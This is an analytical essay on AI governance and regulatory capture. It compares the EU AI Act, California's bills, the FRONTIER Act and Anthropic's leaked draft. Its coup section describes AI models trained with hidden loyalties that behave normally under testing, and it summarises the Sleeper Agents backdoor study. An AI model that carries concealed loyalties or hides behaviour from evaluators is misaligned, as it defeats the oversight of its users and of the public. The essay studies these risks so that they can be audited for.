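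The nuclear precedent is also less one-sided than its critics suggest. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began the diplomatic campaign that led to the NPT, and in 1967 Latin American states agreed to ban the weapons from their own region. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, but a country that gives up the bomb benefits if its neighbours give it up too.

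Wider participation would also make the limits work better. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests this may be the strongest argument for including more states, because people who want to misuse AI can move or hide where they are. Gomes adds that restrictions without an alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. He would build safeguards into the chips themselves and create an international body like the IAEA. These measures might let poorer countries keep access to open-weight models with less risk. But a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so those countries would also need a real say in who could switch the safeguards on.

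Some countries that do not lead in AI already want limits. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called for tests before models are deployed, independent evaluation and common standards. At its launch, 22 leaders supported the appeal. Neither country is probably trying to protect a national lead in frontier AI, although both are rich and allied to the United States.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses alongside the NPT, may be the fairer precedent. Every member, including the United States and Russia, gives up chemical weapons. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing models that give expert help with biological weapons, with no exception for the countries that wrote the ban. A rule that only stops foreigners from using a model is harder to defend as protection for everyone. When the US government partly relaxed its June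 restrictions, it at first reserved Anthropic's Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies, so defenders elsewhere could not use it to find flaws in their own systems.

Chatham House, which criticised those restrictions, still wants a minimum level of global governance, including monitoring, information sharing and emergency channels between governments. It calls this a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

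## The case that limiting power is part of safety

Some safety researchers agree with critics that AI rules are really about power, whether of companies or of strong states, but see nothing wrong with that. They argue that control of very capable AI by a few people would be among the worst hazards AI could create, so a rule that prevents it is as much a safety rule as one against bioweapons.

The head of at least one leading developer partly agrees. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He reasoned that these companies run the data centres, know best how to use their models, and could try to brainwash the tens or hundreds of millions of people who talk to those models. Amodei risks little by saying so, but the critics and one of the people they criticise do agree about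 the hazard.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how a small group could use AI to seize a country. At present nobody can do this alone, because a coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

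Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 officers, each 90 per cent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officers watch what the others do, but a plot that needs fewer people is harder to stop.

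The most direct way for a head of government to remove this check is to replace the people in the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey no one else. Many countries expect soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders, but an AI system will refuse them only if someone trains it to.

Someone who holds no office could use hidden loyalties instead. The head of an AI company might train a model to secretly serve their interests while behaving normally in tests, and then sell it to the army. Since models now help to build their successors, this model might pass its loyalty on to later ones. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Reacting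 to a date is much simpler than serving one person through years of varied work, so the experiment shows only that part of the scenario is feasible.

The people who run an AI project could also use their exclusive access to gather power before anyone knew. For some months, they might have abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy that nobody else could match. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a mild example of exclusive access, since it kept a hacking tool from criminals but also limited it to a few people. Competitors may catch up within months, which limits the advantage, but a coup can take only days.

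The full scenario is still some way off because no army can yet do without soldiers. Exclusive access seems the most immediate danger because it requires neither robots nor deception. Ordinary safety tests would also miss much of what Davidson and colleagues fear. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly would pass a test for loss of control even if the developer was planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to adopt rules against misuse that bind their own executives, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one developer.

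### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human needs reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also depend on people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

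In the United States, labour income has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies have to please ordinary people because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, that income would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what most people want.

Their argument about the state runs as follows:

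1. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to invest in them and to keep their cooperation, which has often led to wider political rights.
2. As AI does more of the work, more of the revenue comes from AI companies' profits.
3. AI also takes over jobs in the police, the army and the civil service, where people could once refuse an order or use their discretion.
4. The government then loses little by ignoring its citizens, even if it continues to hold elections.

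Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them. Norway is one exception. It has had large oil revenues for decades and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. That suggests countries would do well to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces much of the workforce.

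Competition drives the process. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each step may look sensible, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked, so making individual models follow instructions is not enough to prevent the outcome.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations can give the job back to people. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, and that step needs its own argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI's progress since early 2025 makes this assumption easier to accept,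 but a war or a political backlash could still interrupt that progress.

The remedies are the weakest part of the theory, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. For now, legislators could most easily use the paper's proposals for measurement, such as tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

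### Restricting access or dispersing control

If AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, the obvious response is to let fewer people have it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this approach nonproliferation and criticises it. The essay treats AI as a transformative but controllable technology, like electricity. Its examples of nonproliferation include licences to build powerful models, bans on open-weight models, and export controls.

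Whether nonproliferation helps depends on which danger worries you most. If it is a superintelligent system escaping control, nonproliferation helps, because governments can watch five developers more easily than five thousand. If it is people using AI against each other, nonproliferation makes the danger worse, because it gives the few who hold powerful AI an advantage over everyone else. Making AI widely available has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a compromise between the two positions is unlikely to work, and that policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

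Concentration also creates technical weaknesses. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that safety research needs. And a country that relied on keeping models scarce would be poorly prepared for a theft or leak.

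Some of their case looks weaker than it did in April 2025. They argued then that automated discovery of software flaws tends to favour defenders, so restricting it would be counterproductive. Models have since broken into AISI's hardened network, although nobody was defending it at the time. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It also accepts that restricting access may give defenders time to prepare, but only a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

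The two camps therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Someone who fears coups can accept a head start for defenders if it is short and many of them get it. Three months of early access for 50 organisations with different owners is much less dangerous than three months for one company and one intelligence agency.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing society so that an attack or accident does less damage, whoever causes it. This doesn't require anyone to decide who may build a model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can guard against engineered diseases by screening their orders better. To guard against hacking, governments can help hospitals test their own systems and pay people who report flaws.

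Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. Three of them, they argue, would help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building up knowledge and capacity, for instance through research on risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers
- direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

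The remaining group is promoting competition, releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. They recommend these measures more cautiously, because the measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and announce STABL, a research organisation that will work on it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on alignment or nonproliferation alone. They also want to reform institutions. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will benefit slowly if clinical trials still take years. Many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks and many critics of AI are content to leave them in place, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would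 ask how to make the trials faster.

That is sensible for drug trials, but some bottlenecks are also checks on power. An official who must approve every deportation slows a ministry down but can also refuse to approve an unlawful deportation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, reformers should keep some of these people even where AI could do the work faster and with fewer mistakes.

Other researchers agree that preparation is lagging. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that there are detailed plans for building and aligning AI, but a lack of discussion about preparing society to absorb it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Governments often don't know where they are weakest, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*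 (2025) proposes indicators for judging how vulnerable and resilient a country is.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for the neglect of resilience. To improve it, the US government would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and reach thousands of local organisations, none of which it does well. Restricting a few AI companies takes only executive action and puts the burden on the people who created the risk. If this explanation is right, a government that struggles to pass ordinary laws will tend to choose measures that centralise power, even if nobody in it wants more power.

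### Which measures centralise power

The table sorts the main proposals by their usual effect on power, with the circumstances that can weaken or reverse that effect.

| Measure | Usual effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Centralises: fewer companies can build models, and officials can refuse them | A licence can oblige a company to admit auditors and limit what its own executives may do with a model |
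| Secret testing | Centralises: only the developer and an agency know what a model can do | Brief secrecy about a flaw that nobody has repaired yet protects everyone |
| Early access for selected users | Centralises | Disperses power somewhat if the users are numerous and independent of each other |
| Public disclosure of tests and incidents | Disperses | Reports that go only to a government add to its power |
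| Whistleblower protection | Disperses | Achieves little if it covers few employees, or if they can report only to the people they suspect |
| Several independent evaluators | Disperses | Achieves little if developers can pick the most lenient |
| Open-weight models | Disperses the use of AI | Leaves chips and data centres with the same few owners, and gives attackers the models too |
| Buying from several developers | Disperses | Fails if the products all rely on the same underlying model |

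Small details of a law can therefore matter a great deal. An engineer who finds strange examples in the training data might be the person most likely to notice a hidden loyalty, but the narrow whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 may not cover that engineer. Even licensing, which the FRONTIER Act would require for evaluators, could disperse power, because evaluators who have to meet an official standard depend less on pleasing the developers who hire them. It would concentrate power if the government licensed only one or two evaluators.

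Safety can also require secrecy. If developers published their models' weights, nobody could have exclusive access, but criminals would have access too. Companies therefore have good reason to guard the weights while disclosing what the models can do and which instructions they follow. Disclosure may alert the public to a dangerous model, but it can't stop anyone from using the model.

### An authority that can restrain AI companies

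Someone would have to enforce the measures that bind companies, and an authority that could make the largest AI companies comply would itself be very powerful. It could inspect models that nobody else had seen, and with licensing powers it could decide which companies survive. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and senior officials among the people who might stage a coup, so transferring control from companies to a government may only change who can abuse it.

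Kulveit and colleagues show how even a well-meaning government could gain power over its citizens. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes the profits to support people who lost their wages. This solves the economic problem but leaves those people dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Likewise, a government that regulates AI's influence on culture to protect its citizens from manipulation gains power over what they read and hear.

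Kapoor and Narayanan worry that as training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities scarce will have to restrict more and more, starting with open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers may travel. They see the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a warning. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed to require a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows that governments overreach, but also that courts can help to correct them. But in Kapoor and Narayanan's other example, terrorists' use of dynamite helped to justify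 an expansion of FBI surveillance, which Americans largely accepted.

They propose that an intervention should need stronger justification if it anticipates harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By that standard, a statute that requires tests is easier to justify than an emergency order that blocks a model, although both restrict developers because of what other people might do.

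Dividing authority over AI is a better answer than leaving AI companies alone. Companies left alone would keep their power, and voters cannot remove a chief executive. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a new centre of power beside people, the state and companies, and applies the constitutional principles of separated powers and federalism to all four. In practice, one agency might write the criteria, independent evaluators might test systems against them, and a court might hear appeals. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers least to countries where the government is most likely to abuse control of AI.

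Divided authority is also slow. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak, partly because only a court could block a release. A law could instead let officials delay a release for a few weeks on their own and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Many countries handle arrests this way. The police can hold a suspect for a day or two, but only a court can keep the person in custody longer.

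## Who asked for the rules and who weakened them

Nearly every AI company says it supports sensible regulation, so the changes companies request to draft bills are better evidence of what they want. Requests for stricter rules would point to entry-barrier capture, while requests for exemptions or delays would point to corrosive capture.

### Studies of industry influence

Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost keeps newcomers out anyway. The other pointed out that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer true. A former congressional staffer said that a large company can ask for a law that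 requires what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map influence more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, the revolving door between government and industry, and hyping technology. Two team members then independently read 100 news articles and noted which mechanisms each one described. Together they identified 249 instances.

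The 249 cases are not necessarily all regulatory capture. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misreading laws on privacy, copyright and competition. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without having changed it, and this would be capture only if the company's influence also explained why nobody enforced the law.

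The count also depends heavily on who did the counting and which articles they read. At first, the two readers identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 and on none in 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on, but another team using the same list might well get a different total. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and 40 per cent of these mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits, and only 3 per cent of these mentioned lobbying. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

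Their study is more useful as a record of the arguments that accompany industry influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Both are arguments for fewer rules, not for rules that would shut out competitors. But the latest articles date from March 2025, well before several leading companies began asking for binding limits.

Companies might also capture officials by supplying so much technical evidence that nobody in government can check it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI and found the opposite. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations,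 which often speak for businesses, cited more legal and government sources than businesses did, possibly because the two divide the work.

These numbers cover what people sent to agencies and don't measure how agencies used it. A company that can meet officials in private also has less need to cite sources in its comments. Earlier research on whether comments matter is mixed. Tran and colleagues report that some studies found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

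### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, and companies wanted to keep it that way. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. After ChatGPT made such models famous, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for them, and lobbying intensified. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Another described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

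Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder in and adviser to the French startup Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct.

They did not succeed. The final Act kept binding duties and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the strictest category. Mistral's part in the campaign is also hard to classify as either kind of capture, because an exemption would have weakened the Act but might have helped a small European company compete with much larger American ones.

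The Act left many details to a code of practice, which companies helped to draft. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Meta still found the code too strict and refused to sign the final version in July 2025. Most other leading developers signed.

### Was the EU's delay a case of capture?

The decision to postpone the Act's high-risk rules is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's three requirements, because the companies' request is public. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The EU adopted the delay in May 2026.

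Carpenter and Moss first ask for an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. One candidate is the law as legislators passed it in 2024, which would have protected people from high-risk uses such as hiring and credit-scoring software from August 2026. Those people will now wait another 16 months. The official reason is that the technical standards are missing. That would justify a delay that ends when the standards arrive, and the Commission's proposal worked roughly like that, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final amendment fixes the date, which lets companies plan but makes people wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

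The second requirement, that policy moved towards what industry wanted, is clearly met. The third is harder to judge because, although the companies certainly acted deliberately, it is unclear whether their letter changed the outcome. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to "simplify" the Act, but this is hard to reconcile with its refusal in July. The reversal might suggest that pressure worked, but the standards bodies missed their second deadline in August, between the refusal and the proposal, so the Commission also had a new reason to change its mind.

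Companies may also have contributed to the lack of standards. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies could be deliberately delaying the standards bodies' work. If so, the official reason for the delay would itself be a result of industry influence. But this was one person's suspicion in early 2024, and confirming it would require evidence from the committees' records. For now, capture is plausible but unproven. If it did happen, it was weak capture, because the rules will still apply eventually and the public is better off with them than without them.

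### California's two bills

SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied to the leading developers and hardly any startups. Companies therefore had little to gain from it as a way to burden their competitors, but good reason to support it if they wanted a safety law with limited side effects.

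Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did many startups and some academics, who worried about liability for open-weight models. After Anthropic asked for changes, legislators dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it.

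Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which asks much less of developers:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | More than $1 billion |
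| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a risk framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025.

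The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is what corrosive capture would look like, but it could also reflect the advice of experts Newsom consulted after the veto, who recommended starting with transparency. Nobody has shown that he would have signed SB 1047 if the companies had stayed silent. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed strict safety rules that would have exempted almost all of their smaller competitors, which is strong evidence against the idea that they wanted such rules to protect their position.

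### The fight over preemption

As more states considered AI laws, companies asked the federal government for relief from them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should not have to follow state rules. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, but an executive order cannot override state law by itself.

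The moratorium was the clearest attempt at corrosive capture in the American record, since it would have removed protections and offered nothing in return. More recent bills offer a trade. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden state laws for three years and, in exchange, created federal duties for frontier developers. These included audits by independent organisations that a federal office would license, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

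One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a federal law can override state laws immediately, but it takes years to develop good tests and train people to run them. If Congress does not allow for this, developers could spend those years without effective state or federal rules.

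Companies and investors also tried to influence who would vote on such bills. In 2023 Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, said their firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Ahead of the 2026 elections, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched with more than $100 million. The group wanted a single national policy instead of separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Meta set up its own campaign groups.

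On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The opponents of state regulation began with far more money. These sums were early commitments, not campaign totals, but they show that the leading developers disagree. Anthropic's donation could reflect concern about safety or a belief that regulation would suit it better than its competitors. The law Anthropic drafted can help us choose between these explanations.

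### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices the draft that later leaked.

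The table compares the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), with Anthropic's draft, as described in Hashim and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
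| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it first, and the developer can then challenge the order | The department must first persuade a federal court, which owes its judgement no deference |
| State law | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides similar rules, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
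| Stricter standards later | The department can set and update them | Only Congress can set them |

Licensing matters because both texts let evaluators take money from the developers they judge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make evaluators prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. It would also discourage leniency by taking away an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft forbids only payments that depend on the result, so an evaluator on a fixed fee who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

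The FRONTIER Act's blocking power is also much quicker. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days, and for up to 90 days after a written finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Extending the suspension would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. An official could still abuse this power for a few weeks, but couldn't keep doing so indefinitely without facing a judge.

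The FRONTIER Act has its own weaknesses. Under the bill, a model's safeguards would count as adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer who expected a model to cure several diseases could justify a high catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could also raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The bill would therefore do little to keep startups out of the market, but a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would avoid the ongoing assessment.

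Supporters of regulation disagree about how much these flaws matter. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because evaluators can update their methods without waiting for Congress (King). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more cautious.

### Anthropic's reply

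An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the company's draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

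Cimino said that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He argued that Congress should override state AI safety rules only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said that courts should guard against abuse of the government's blocking power, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He added that the federal draft's damage thresholds, which were a compromise in California, came from that state's law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

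Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also denied that the draft was the strong federal standard Cimino described. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's defence of the text in October.

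Whether Anthropic was weakening regulation depends on what its draft is compared with. The draft would have added federal safety duties where there are none, but it was weaker than the bill already before Congress and would have taken powers away from the states. Hashim suspects that Anthropic mainly wanted protection from an administration that had already acted against it. That would explain why Anthropic wanted a court to approve any order to block a model, but not why it wanted evaluators to certify themselves, since licensing them would not let officials shut Anthropic down.

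The draft does not look like an attempt to keep out competitors either, because a company trying to shut out startups would want evaluators to be expensive, and self-certified ones would probably be cheap.

### Which kind of capture the record supports

The best evidence for entry-barrier capture is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings, of which this was the first. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so companies had an excellent opportunity to argue for licensing.

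But Altman was less enthusiastic about actual laws. In the same month he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require a licence. SB 53 is closer to the tactic that the former congressional staffer described, because it requires developers to publish a risk framework, which the leading ones already did. But this requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not burden startups.

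The evidence therefore suggests corrosive capture, though it is stronger for companies trying to weaken the rules than for their succeeding. Companies have repeatedly asked for exemptions, delays and preemption, and the laws have often changed in their favor, but nobody has shown how much of that change they caused. They have also lost some important fights, including the one over the ten-year moratorium.

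Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appealed for strict limits in November 2026, which may mark a real change. If Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill in 2027, the amendments the companies request will help show what they want. A company seeking protection from competitors would ask Congress to make smaller developers hire licensed evaluators too, while one trying to avoid regulation would ask that evaluators not need a licence.

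## Who pays for compliance

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies, but how much this protects large companies depends on the threshold at which a rule starts to apply.

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, mostly for lawyers, testers and auditors. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 million spends 25 per cent. If legislators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing. A company just above the threshold spends about 1 per cent of its revenue, 20 times the largest company's share, but probably won't survive or fail because of it.

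The exemption removes most of the entry barrier, although compliance costs as much as before for anyone still covered. Critics who say a law shuts out startups therefore need to check its thresholds first.

### Where the rules start to apply

Laws on frontier models combine thresholds for training compute with thresholds for the developer's revenue or spending. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

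| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53, strictest duties | 10²⁶ | $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Follows California's |
| FRONTIER Act, frameworks and yearly audits | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
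| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development |

Models above these compute thresholds are easier to count than the companies that develop them. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and that Epoch expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Because one company can release several models a year, there will be far fewer companies than models above the thresholds.

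Every developer above the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, whatever its size, would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill's expensive duties would probably fall only on the "handful of companies" that Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, describes as its only focus (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers covered by the June draft that led to the bill.

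Depending on its wording, an exemption meant for startups can also exempt a rich company with a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework would cover a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on a frontier model but uses it only internally and has no revenue, because either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the laboratory would not need a published risk framework or an audit. SB 53's strictest duties would not apply either, because they depend on revenue.

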